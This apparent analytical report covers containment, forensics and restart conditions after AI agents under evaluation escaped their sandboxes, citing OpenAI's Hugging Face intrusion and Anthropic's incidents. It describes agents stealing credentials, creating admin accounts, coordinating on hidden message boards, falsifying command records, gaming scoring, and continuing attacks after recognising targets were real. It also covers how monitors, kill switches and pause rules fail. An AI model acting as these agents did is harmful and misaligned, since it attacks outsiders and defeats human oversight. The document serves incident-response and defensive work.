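California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, arguing that the attack was foreseeable because the company knew its models were dangerous but ran them in a flawed test environment without adequate oversight, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. The June alert gives these allegations some support, since responders knew that agents were moving through the network, but it doesn't show that anyone expected the agents to attack another company.

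### Thirty minutes to prove an alert false

The most serious alerts from OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors page the safety, security and research teams. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. Previously, someone had to make a case for stopping a run.

CyberScoop reports that unresolved problems will pause the work automatically, but OpenAI's documents describe pausing it as the responders' duty. OpenAI was still developing a system to end evaluations when nobody answers a page, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

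The rule could have made a large difference on 19 July. Responders began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. A pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before they read the secrets. This assumes that OpenAI would have given the alert its highest severity and applied the rule to a security tool. OpenAI has announced the rule only for chain-of-thought monitors. AISI isolated its machines within an hour of its own alert, although the decision was easier once its staff had found a malicious proposal on a real project.

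It is less clear how the rule would have applied on 27 June. An agent had carried out the port sweep, so the alert was not false in the literal sense. The responders would have had to pause the run if "false" means that the activity did not happen, but they might have cleared the alert in ten minutes and carried on if it means that the activity was not dangerous. OpenAI should define an alert as false only if the agent did nothing outside its task.

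An agent can also do a lot in half an hour. On 11 July, the agents posted live Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after the first disclosure of data. Even if responders had been paged at the moment of disclosure, they would still have had four minutes left to deliberate when the credentials were posted. The rule is much more useful for early signs. The agents had regained internet access more than three days before they got anything out of Hugging Face, so a pause when they regained access would have been in plenty of time.

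The main drawback of pausing a run whenever a serious alert isn't cleared within 30 minutes is that it interrupts harmless runs. Suppose a team gets 20 serious alerts in a month, of which one is real. If it clears 12 of the 19 false ones in time, it has to pause for the other seven as well as for the real one. If each needless pause lasts four hours, the team loses 28 hours of work that month. A four-hour pause would also take up 6–8% of the 48 to 72 hours in which Irregular usually has to finish a set of evaluations.

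Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a pause prevents. Let *c* be the cost of a needless pause, *h* the extra harm if a real incident continues, and *p* the probability that an unresolved alert is real. Pausing is the better choice when

*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *c*.

In the example, one of the eight unresolved alerts is real, so *p* is 12.5%, and pausing is better if the harm is more than seven times the cost of a needless pause. The harm from an intrusion into another company's production systems easily exceeds that. OpenAI later had to pause training and hold back its largest planned run, at what it calls significant cost, so even an operator that ignored the harm to outsiders would probably have done better to stop in June. But if only one unresolved alert in 1,000 were real, the harm would have to be more than 999 times the cost, which is a good reason to apply the rule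 only to serious and fairly accurate alerts.

The rule may also lead responders to clear alerts too quickly, because they know that doubt will stop a colleague's experiment. Whoever sets the severity levels may be tempted to keep awkward cases out of the top level. Someone outside the evaluation team should therefore review a sample of cleared and downgraded alerts. Frequent false pages at night would also tire staff, who would then make worse decisions about real ones.

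The 30 minutes start only when someone gets the page, so the rule doesn't limit how long OpenAI takes to send it. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, as did the start of the intrusion at Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI said that its most severe alerts would page staff at any hour, but the working-hours limit apparently still covers most evaluations, so the 30 minutes for a weekend alert could start as late as Monday. Automatic shutdown would avoid that delay if it worked reliably, but Tom's Hardware mentions a more recent incident in which an OpenAI "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

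## Which containment steps work, and in what order?

Stopping an agent takes several steps because its effects can outlast it. An agent under test usually works in a loop. A program called the harness sends the transcript to the model, the model replies with a command, and the harness runs that command in the sandbox and returns the result. Ending the run breaks this loop, but a program the agent started earlier may still be running in the sandbox, and an account it registered on a public website will still exist.

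### From ending the runs to rebuilding

Responders should stop the agents first, because a running agent can react to the other containment steps. OpenAI found that the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion had learned in training to probe their environment, particularly when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Cutting the network while such an agent is running may therefore prompt it to look for another way out. Responders should stop every run of the evaluation, as they did at AISI, because agents in separate runs may be sharing what they find. Stopping the agents doesn't stop programs they have already installed elsewhere. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents had left a program on the company's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Ending the runs at OpenAI would have stopped the commands, but the program would have kept checking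 until Hugging Face removed it.

Isolating the test machines cuts any background programs off from other systems. It has to block access to the operator's internal services as well as the internet, since OpenAI's agents got out through an internal service. Programs on an isolated machine keep running, though, and an agent that has copied a password may be able to use it from another machine.

Revoking credentials ends access that would continue after responders end a run or isolate its machine. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents obtained access tokens for the package service that were valid for a year, and neither step would have cancelled them. ExecutiveGov reported that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted more attention to revocation and to containment based on an agent's permissions. Responders should revoke every credential the agent could have read, even if they saw it use only one. Revocation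 fails if the agent has stolen the key a service uses to sign credentials, because the agent can then issue itself new ones until the operator replaces the key. Some credentials may also belong to outsiders, who have to revoke them themselves.

Closing the outbound routes, including any shared service that can fetch things from the internet, protects outsiders from machines that responders don't yet know about. If all traffic passes through one gateway, the operator can close it with a single change as it ends the runs, though this also interrupts everyone else who uses the gateway. Agents may still be able to move around inside the network, and traffic may still come in. On 19 July, agents created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud account that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Blocking outbound traffic would not have removed those entry points.

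Operators also need to withdraw access to the model and disable the evaluation everywhere to keep the incident from starting again. The first step protects other teams' tests, and the second prevents a colleague or an automatic schedule from launching the evaluation. Withdrawing only the model that led the attack on Hugging Face would not have stopped the agents that regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service on 19 July, because they ran on a different model. Disabling only the hacking evaluation would not have been enough either, because on 8 May an agent in training tried to get internet access when it could not open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet.

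Responders can then remove the accounts, messages and files that the agents left, after saving a copy of each. CISA did this with a May 2026 leak unrelated to AI, in which a contractor's public repository exposed the agency's cloud keys. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense* that the agency took the repository out of public view, kept a copy for the investigation, took its development environment offline and replaced the credentials. Removing files does not delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

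Rebuilding replaces machines that an agent may have altered in ways nobody has found. It does not change the model, and any weakness in the original design will also be in the new machines.

### Isolating a machine or switching it off

A computer's memory holds its running programs, their open connections, and often passwords and decryption keys. All of this disappears when the power goes off. Isolating the machine leaves it running, so investigators can still copy its memory, but a program on it can keep deleting files.

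| Action | Memory | Disk | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate, leave running | Available, but changing | Available, but programs can alter it | Local logs continue, and programs may alter them |
| Pause and save a snapshot | Kept as it was at that moment | Kept | Kept |
| Switch off | Lost | Usually kept, but unreadable if the only decryption key was in memory | Kept if already on disk or stored elsewhere |
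| Delete | Lost | Usually lost | Kept only if stored elsewhere |

Pausing the sandbox is the best choice for most evaluations. Many sandboxes are virtual machines, and the software that runs them can pause one and save its memory and disk together. A paused machine cannot send or delete anything. Switching the machine off makes sense if responders cannot pause or isolate it, or if a program on it is destroying data faster than they can copy it.

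Many test systems automatically delete a sandbox when its run ends, so ending a run the normal way can erase the evidence. Responders should turn off automatic deletion before ending any runs, or pause the runs instead. Even then, some evidence may already be gone. At 17:11 UTC on 19 July, 26 minutes before OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs, workloads and storage that agents had created were deleted. OpenAI's timeline does not identify who deleted them, but the agents are the most likely cause.

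Investigators of an AI incident also need the model. The transcript contains most of the information an agent has about its run, so investigators with the transcript and an exact copy of the model can restart the agent from any point, as Anthropic did after AISI's incident. The October guidance therefore recommends keeping the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that define its behaviour) and its checkpoints (copies saved during training). National Law Review also lists the test environments, network logs and refused tool calls, and suggests that companies reconcile keeping this material with their privacy and data-deletion rules before an incident.

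The test machine should send its logs to separate storage as soon as it writes them. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) describes advice to keep evidence in storage that nobody can alter, and a federal baseline of keeping logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The baseline seems a sensible minimum for evaluators too. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and that it went undetected for 72 days. An operator that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had little left to examine by then.

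### OpenAI's two attempts

OpenAI tried to contain its agents twice in July 2026. The table compares what it did.

| | 5–7 July | From 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Cyber evaluations interrupted until 7 July | Stopped all active ExploitGym runs and six workloads that agents had created |
| Package service | Took it offline, kept its storage and rebuilt it | Blocked agents' access, then removed it from their environment |
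| Accounts and credentials | Revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving new workloads a shared one | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| Message board | Not recognised as a problem by those leading the response | Disabled 311 repositories that agents used for messages |
| Outbound traffic | Restricted what agents could request from the service | Denied all of it at first |
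| Evaluation | Resumed on 7 July | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all |
| Model | No restriction reported | Locked down the weights by 23 July and stopped related training and use on 25 July |

The response on 5 July was quick, and a rebuilt package service was running at 01:16 UTC the next morning, about five and a half hours after responders opened the incident. But the service still connected the agents to the outside world, and OpenAI had fixed only the flaws it knew about. On 8 July, the agents reached the internet through the same service again, using a flaw OpenAI had not known about.

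The repair also did not address the agents' behaviour, which the leaders of the response had not understood, and the agents soon built another message board. An early sign of trouble had come at 12:56 UTC on 6 July, when the rebuilt service refused three attempts to reach outside addresses. The refusals suggested that the repair was working, but also that something on the research network was still trying to connect to the outside.

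Material that the agents left behind made a later incident worse. On 19 July, agents found a stolen signing key in the package service's stored files and used it to become administrators again. The key was apparently stolen on 13 July, so it cannot explain the failure of 8 July. But the later incident shows that an agent can skip the hard part of an attack by using what another agent left behind, even when the two run on different models.

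From 19 July, OpenAI's response was much broader, but parts of it were slow. An administrator account that an agent created at 16:48 UTC that day lasted until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after responders had begun stopping runs. OpenAI's staff reported that all workloads using the model family had been shut down by 23 July, but they then found another checkpoint still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Developers need to know everywhere a model is running to be able to withdraw it quickly.

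OpenAI's account records no further intrusion by these agents after 20 July, so the broader response seems to have worked. The company took most of the measures within about a day, which makes it hard to tell which were necessary. Denying outbound traffic and removing the package service would probably have been enough to protect outsiders in the short term. The restrictions on the model and the evaluation gave OpenAI time to find out why the agents behaved as they did.

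### Stop at once or keep watching?

Security teams that find a human intruder sometimes watch for a while before they act. An intruder with several ways in may notice when one is closed, switch to another and become harder to follow. Evaluators also have a reason to watch because they ran the test to learn what the model does. An agent that has just written to a stranger might go on to attack that person or might stop on its own, and evaluators who end the run at that point won't find out which. Stopping the first suspicious run within a minute could also prevent them from discovering that it was working with others.

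The strongest reason to stop is that outsiders who have not agreed to the risk may be in danger. The harm is accidental until the operator notices the attack, after which the operator is choosing to let it continue. The harm can also grow quickly. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. According to MeriTalk, participants in NIST's workshop warned that agents' failures may develop faster than people can react.

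Letting an agent continue in order to watch it is worthwhile only if someone is studying what it does. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let a run continue had the same effect as watching, though nobody seems to have intended that. Two days later, the agents had gained a lasting ability to run their own code on the package service, and responders took another six days to recognise the compromise.

Evaluators can also learn much of what they need after stopping a run. They often have the agent's written reasoning and can replay the run in simulation, whereas people investigating a human intruder have to infer the plan from traces. Replays may mislead if the model recognises the simulation, and they cannot show what other agents would have done at the time. Letting the agent continue with simulated replies would show more, but this is safe only if the sandbox is sealed, and OpenAI wrongly thought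 its own was.

The failure of 5 July is a good reason to learn more before restarting, but not to let agents run longer. OpenAI had already interrupted its evaluations and could have studied the agents' behaviour for as long as it liked, but it resumed two days later. If an agent can reach anyone outside the test, the operator should stop it immediately and investigate afterwards.

### The ten practices

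NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers containment in several of its ten practices. The table gives their original titles.

| Practice | Stage | What it involves | Containment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design and Implement Technical Controls | Prepare | Limits on access, and ways to block or end agents' activity | Yes |
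| 2. Build Organizational and Personnel Response Readiness | Prepare | Severity scores, drills and a channel for outside reports | Yes |
| 3. Monitor for Unexpected Activity | Detect | A defined scope for each agent, and monitoring at every layer | No |
| 4. Validate and Secure Monitors to Improve Operational Integrity | Detect | Monitors that agents cannot reach, and tests that attack them | No |
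| 5. Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence | Respond | Copies of models, environments and logs | Indirectly, since it limits what responders may delete |
| 6. Mitigate and Shut Down Undesired Activity | Respond | Shutdown, revocation, rebuilding and removal of hidden access | Yes |
| 7. Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity | Recover | Checks and approval before a restart | Yes |
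| 8. Coordinate with Affected Parties | Report | Notice to those whose systems agents compromised or exploited | No |
| 9. Notify Government | Report | Required reports, then voluntary ones | No |
| 10. Share Information Publicly | Report | Publication of details where appropriate | No |

Practice 1, which has the most detail on preparing for containment, recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. The operator discards each machine after one run, so an agent cannot leave anything there for the next agent. Practice 1 also recommends limiting communication between agents to intended channels, and having a written policy for responding to defined scenarios that software enforces automatically. The agencies want operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. Under that assumption, OpenAI's response of 5 July would have looked inadequate, because it relied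 on the package service having no other serious flaws.

Practice 6 recommends automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. The Vanguard USA adds that shutdown policies should also apply when a monitor stops working or someone has tampered with it. This will sometimes interrupt a harmless run because of a software fault, but without a working monitor the operator cannot know that the run is harmless.

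Mitiga's co-founder criticises the guidance in TechRadar for leaving identity, including access tokens, off its list of layers to monitor. The omission matters because responders can't be sure they have revoked every credential unless they know which ones the agent obtained. Mitiga sells security services, but OpenAI's experience with shared credentials and new administrator accounts supports the criticism.

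According to a Russian summary, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), the guidance treats its five stages as one system and does not rank them. Operators must therefore decide for themselves what to do first.

### Conditions for a restart

Practice 7 sets fairly strict conditions for restarting, as summarised by National Law Review. The operator should rebuild from verified copies of the model, harness and machines, fix or report the flaws the agent exploited, and check that the monitors, logs, allow-lists and stop mechanisms work. It should also show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Someone then records the decision to restart and the remaining risk. Under practice 2, senior leadership must be satisfied with that risk.

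OpenAI's repair might have met several of these conditions on 7 July. A replay of the June attack would probably have failed against the repaired service, making the repair look successful, but the agents did not repeat that attack. Because a replay tests only whether an old route is closed, operators should also let agents look for new routes in a sealed copy of the repaired system before they restart.

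Operators should also be able to explain the agents' behaviour. According to *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля*, the guidance calls for them to establish the root cause as well as fix the exploited flaw. In OpenAI's case, an adequate explanation would have covered the unsolvable tasks, the shared service and the training that had rewarded agents for probing their environment. An operator may never be certain of the cause, but it should at least have an explanation that predicts what the agents will try next, and test that prediction.

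If the incident happened during training, resuming from the latest checkpoint could preserve what the model learned from it. Penalising the behaviour until it disappears from the transcripts could teach the model to hide it. The guidance recommends "training-safe recovery", which means restarting in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect. Returning to a checkpoint that predates the behaviour would avoid both problems, but the operator has to know when the behaviour began. OpenAI dates the first message-board post to 12 May, but agents had been writing files to the package service since at least 20 April.

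A gradual restart limits the damage if the explanation for the incident is wrong. After the July incident, OpenAI approved each kind of work separately, with its own restrictions on network access and monitoring. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations. An evaluator could begin with a few runs during working hours, without outbound access and with someone watching, and end the restart the first time a model tries to get out.

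### Preparing for the alert

During an incident, responders will not have time to work out who has the authority to stop what. OpenAI is developing a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by type of work, agent or task. Halting selectively also addresses Japan AISI's concern about suspending too much, since a responder can stop one evaluation without stopping all research.

A stop switch has to work while an agent controls part of the network, so it should run on separate systems, with credentials that no test machine can read. The risk is realistic, because OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool on 19 July. The operator should regularly test the switch on real runs and measure the time from the command until the last machine stops sending data, because a background program could still be running when the screen shows "stopped".

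The people on call need explicit authority to stop a run without first reaching a manager. It makes sense to let many people stop a run but only a few restart it, because a mistaken restart can expose outsiders again, which is worse than the hours of work usually lost to a mistaken stop.

Automatic termination is the fallback if nobody answers an alert. Suppose each person on call has an 80% chance of answering a page within five minutes. An alert then goes unanswered 20% of the time with one person on call, and 0.8% of the time with three if their chances are independent. Often they aren't, because a fault in the paging system or a public holiday can affect all three people. A timer that pauses the runs unless someone answers covers those cases.

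Responders also need lists that are hard to compile during an incident. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon Web Services' customers with security incidents, recommends listing each AI system's keys, service accounts and other credentials beforehand. He also recommends a decision tree for containment that shows what the operator can isolate without breaking its production systems and what harm doing nothing would cause. An evaluator's list should also include every place where the model runs.

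Drills show whether people can carry out these containment steps. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in trouble. The role-play is good practice in making decisions, but it can't show whether the switch works. At least some drills should take place outside working hours and end with someone actually stopping a run.

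### A worked runbook

The operator, alert and times in this illustrative runbook are invented. Forty agents are working overnight on a hacking test, each in its own virtual machine. They are allowed to download tools from three websites through a gateway that can inspect their requests. Three people are on call, and any of them is allowed to stop the evaluation.

| Time | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
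| 02:10 | The gateway detects that run 17 has uploaded a file to one of the websites. The system pauses that run and its machine and pages the first responder. | Agents have no reason to upload anything, so the alert is probably real. |
| 02:15 | Nobody has answered. The system pages the other two responders and sets a timer to pause all the runs at 02:25. | The response cannot depend on one person waking up. |
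| 02:17 | The second responder answers, which cancels the timer, and opens the transcript and the task description. | She needs to know whether the task allowed the upload. |
| 02:20 | She finds that the agent created an account and posted a program for the site's users. She declares an incident. | Nothing in the task permits this, whatever the agent believed about the site. |
| 02:21 | She pauses the other 39 runs with their machines, and closes the gateway. | Other agents may be doing the same or working with run 17. |
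| 02:23 | She checks the network records, finds that one machine did not pause, and isolates it. | A stop command can fail. |
| 02:25 | The third responder joins. He saves a copy of the posted program and asks the website to remove it urgently. | A stranger could run it at any moment. |
| 02:27 | She turns off automatic deletion, saves each machine's memory and disk, starting with run 17, and copies the logs to storage that nobody can alter. | Later steps may destroy evidence. |
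| 02:35 | She revokes every credential that the 40 machines could read, using a list prepared in advance. | An agent may have copied one elsewhere. |
| 02:45 | She withdraws the model from everyone outside the response team and blocks the evaluation from starting. | A scheduled job or a colleague could repeat the incident. |
| 03:10 | The two responders write down what they did and what they still do not know, and call in the person responsible for the investigation. | Others can continue without repeating their work. |
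| 09:00 | The team begins rebuilding the machines. Nobody restarts the evaluation until senior staff have approved the explanation and the tests of the repair. | A repaired machine does not show that the agents will behave differently. |

The other 39 agents kept working for 11 minutes after the alert. The operator could have removed that delay by automatically pausing all 40 runs at 02:10, but then every false alarm would interrupt the whole evaluation. Pausing a run for 15 minutes usually does little harm, although some connections will time out and a few runs may have to restart. Automatic pausing is probably worth those interruptions in a test where agents can reach real people.

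## How is the full extent of an incident established afterwards?

After the agents have stopped, the operator often knows about only one bad action in one run. In the invented overnight test, the responders knew that the agent in run 17 had posted a program on a public website. They still had to find out who had downloaded it, what else that agent had done, and whether any of the other 39 agents had behaved the same way. AISI began with a single pull request and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs.

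### One clock for all the records

Investigators first collect every transcript and network log they can get. Outside parties hold the rest of the evidence. For example, only the website has a record of how many people downloaded run 17's program, and the operator has to ask for that record before the website deletes it.

The clocks behind these records often disagree. Suppose run 17's transcript records the upload at 02:11:30, the gateway's log records it at 02:10:00, and the website's log records the file's arrival at 01:10:01. If the website uses universal time and the operator uses British summer time, that explains an hour of the difference. After that correction, the transcript still shows the agent sending the file 89 seconds after it arrived, so the test machine's clock is probably about a minute and a half fast. The investigators can check this by comparing the times of another event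 in both the transcript and the gateway's log, such as a large download earlier in the night. If the gap is the same, they subtract 90 seconds from every time in the transcript. If the gap has changed, the clock is drifting and the correction has to change with it. Uncorrected times can make an agent that invented a trick appear to have copied it from another.

Investigators next run an automatic search for traces of the known incident, such as the website's address, the name of the account that the agent created, or a distinctive line from its program. A language model can also search for behaviour that has no fixed wording, such as pretending to be somebody else. Experts then read what the searches flag, because a command allowed in one task may be forbidden in another. A confirmed case usually provides new traces to search for, so the investigators repeat the search until they find no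 new cases.

Each step can fail. Some logs may be missing because nobody kept them or because the machine that held them no longer exists. If several agents shared a credential, a log can show that it was used but not by which agent. There may also be too much to read. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the difficulty of understanding "petabytes of agent activity logs" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion faced all of these problems.

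### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the July intrusion without the agents' transcripts, which were at OpenAI. Its own server logs showed what the agents had done on its machines, but not elsewhere. It got the missing information from an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base. While expelling the agents, Hugging Face copied some of their logs from that machine. It then matched the commands in those logs with its own server records, according to the company's technical timeline, quoted by Schneier on Security.

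The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, which Hugging Face grouped into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 actions on 11 July, the busiest day, and 3,779 on 9 July, two days before the agents first got data out of Hugging Face. The total therefore includes a lot of preparation as well as the attack itself. It also includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover. If the company had reached the outside machine a day later, the agents might have wiped it, and the total for the same attack would have been much smaller.

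Hugging Face used its own agents to analyse the log. They rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. The material was hard to interpret. SANS, an organisation that trains security staff, describes events full of agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). An analyst who mistook such code for real rootkits could report a compromise that never happened.

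Hugging Face first tried to investigate the incident with commercial models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests, because the work involved submitting many real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The model also deciphered most of the code and data that the agents had split up and encrypted. Hugging Face ran it in-house, so neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company.

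Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before an incident. The company's business is hosting open models, so it benefits from this advice, but the advice is still good. A commercial provider could exempt genuine investigators from its filters, but SANS argues that an exemption process is no substitute for a model the defender has already tested. A company that discovers an intrusion at a weekend can't wait for a provider to approve its application.

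The reconstruction let Hugging Face describe the damage much more precisely. On 16 July, the company could say only that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company was still checking whether customer data was affected. In its later timeline, it said that the intruder had read the contents of five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks, and some records of search queries.

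### The METR and Redwood analysis

OpenAI had the transcripts that Hugging Face lacked. It published a 37-page report on the incident on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

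OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board. The part of the package service that held it contained about 20 million files and directories. The agents tended to start their messages with "zz", which let the investigators pick out about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of larger files. Once reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

Choosing the transcripts was harder. OpenAI first supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, and for their third visit OpenAI searched for every run that mentioned the message board's location. This search produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300 after removing duplicates. The larger set substantially changed the report. A search for known signs of an attack tends to find the agents that behaved as expected.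 The second search also found agents that had used the board for something else.

To test whether their set of transcripts was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the set had written well over 95% of the messages. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, often because an agent's environment had reset and wiped its recent history, so the set contained only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other investigators could copy this check, since it needs only two separately collected records of the same events.

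The agents shared a credential for the package service, which also made them difficult to tell apart, so the investigators used the transcripts to identify who wrote which messages. The names the agents chose for themselves added to the confusion. For most of the investigation, Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent, and one of the most important organisers. The transcripts gave times only for the start and end of each run, so the investigators estimated when each action took place and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

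No team could have read the transcripts in six days, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Like Hugging Face, they found that the model's cyber classifier hindered their work, until OpenAI let them use the model without it.

These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the other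 agents on the message board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

Their main counts are these:

| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents that used the main message board | About 1,200 |
| Agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 |
| Share of the attacking agents running on an internal research model | About 95%, with nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol |
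| Agents already established on the board that joined the attack | Over 90% of 533 |
| Transcripts in which an agent had falsified the record of a command | At least 96, or about 7% |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small share of them used the main board. Nearly all the agents that had used it for several hours before the attack took part. The falsified commands the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. They found no agent that had managed to edit or delete its transcript afterwards, although a successful forgery would be hard to detect from the transcript alone.

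The reasoning in the transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program. Many of the agents already believed that their own task had no solution. The second explanation is better supported because the agents wrote it down at the time, but the two overlap, and the datasets the agents opened would fit either. The difference matters to evaluators because hiding the solutions more carefully would not have removed the main motive.

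The counts cover only part of what happened, so the total numbers of agents involved and of victims could both be higher. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The review excluded the agents' use of message boards in training since May and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators were not asked whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

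OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from what they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions, but they admit that they kept in mind the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. A commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* calls the terms extremely restrictive and wants investigators to have the same kind of access as American air-crash investigators. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR itself wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In the OpenAI investigation, they could not run the main model, which the company had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Anthropic has since promised METR broader access for a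 review of its own incidents. Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that METR's access will include transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

### Incidents that nobody had noticed

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. On 23 July, the first day of the search, Anthropic found transcripts that suggested internet access and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, in six runs, the earliest from April. In each incident, a Claude model working in a misconfigured Irregular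 test had broken into the systems of a real organisation.

In four of the six runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published the malicious package mentioned earlier, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

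The transcripts contained evidence of both incidents from the start. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, and continued. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A routine search of the transcripts for doubts about whether the environment was real might have found both incidents soon after they happened.

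The victims did not raise the alarm either. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions. The package registry's automatic defences had removed the malicious package, but Anthropic learned of that attack only from its own transcripts.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total includes every run in which a model *could* have had internet access, and in many of them it may have had none. The figure is therefore not the chance that a model with an open connection attacks a stranger. Among the runs of the faulty tests alone, the rate must have been higher, possibly much higher.

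The search also missed a case in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* explains that Anthropic had wanted to publish quickly and had used AI agents to search the transcripts. The agents overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while preparing material for METR.

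The mistake was therefore in choosing which transcripts to search. Reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have helped if the January run was not among them. Investigators can guard against this by starting from a list compiled independently of the search, such as the billing records for every test machine, and accounting for each run on it. Still, Anthropic was probably right to begin with a fast search, which led it to three victims within two days. A complete search would have left those organisations exposed for longer.

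Anthropic then scanned its transcripts again in two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 65 times as many as the July review had covered. Claude reviewed all of these in the second stage. Anthropic says the scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Other developers had used the same evaluator. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular ran the tests behind an incident disclosed by Meta and behind a separate case that OpenAI reported on 4 August. An Irregular spokesperson attributed the Meta incident to the problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular learned of the open connection only from Anthropic's review. The order of events suggests, but does not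 prove, that this review also led to the later discoveries. An evaluator with several customers is best placed to follow up a fault like this one, because it can list every run of the faulty test for all of them, while each developer can search only its own runs.

### Times to detection

The table compares how long these incidents went unrecognised. The times for the Hugging Face intrusion start from the first disclosure of the company's data. Anthropic has given only the month of its earliest incidents, so those times are ranges.

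| Incident | Who noticed, and how | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training run, September | OpenAI, from its monitor of reasoning and tool use | About 18 minutes |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, from combined security signals | Up to 58 hours |
| AISI cyber test, July | AISI, from a network alert | 2.5 to 3.5 days |
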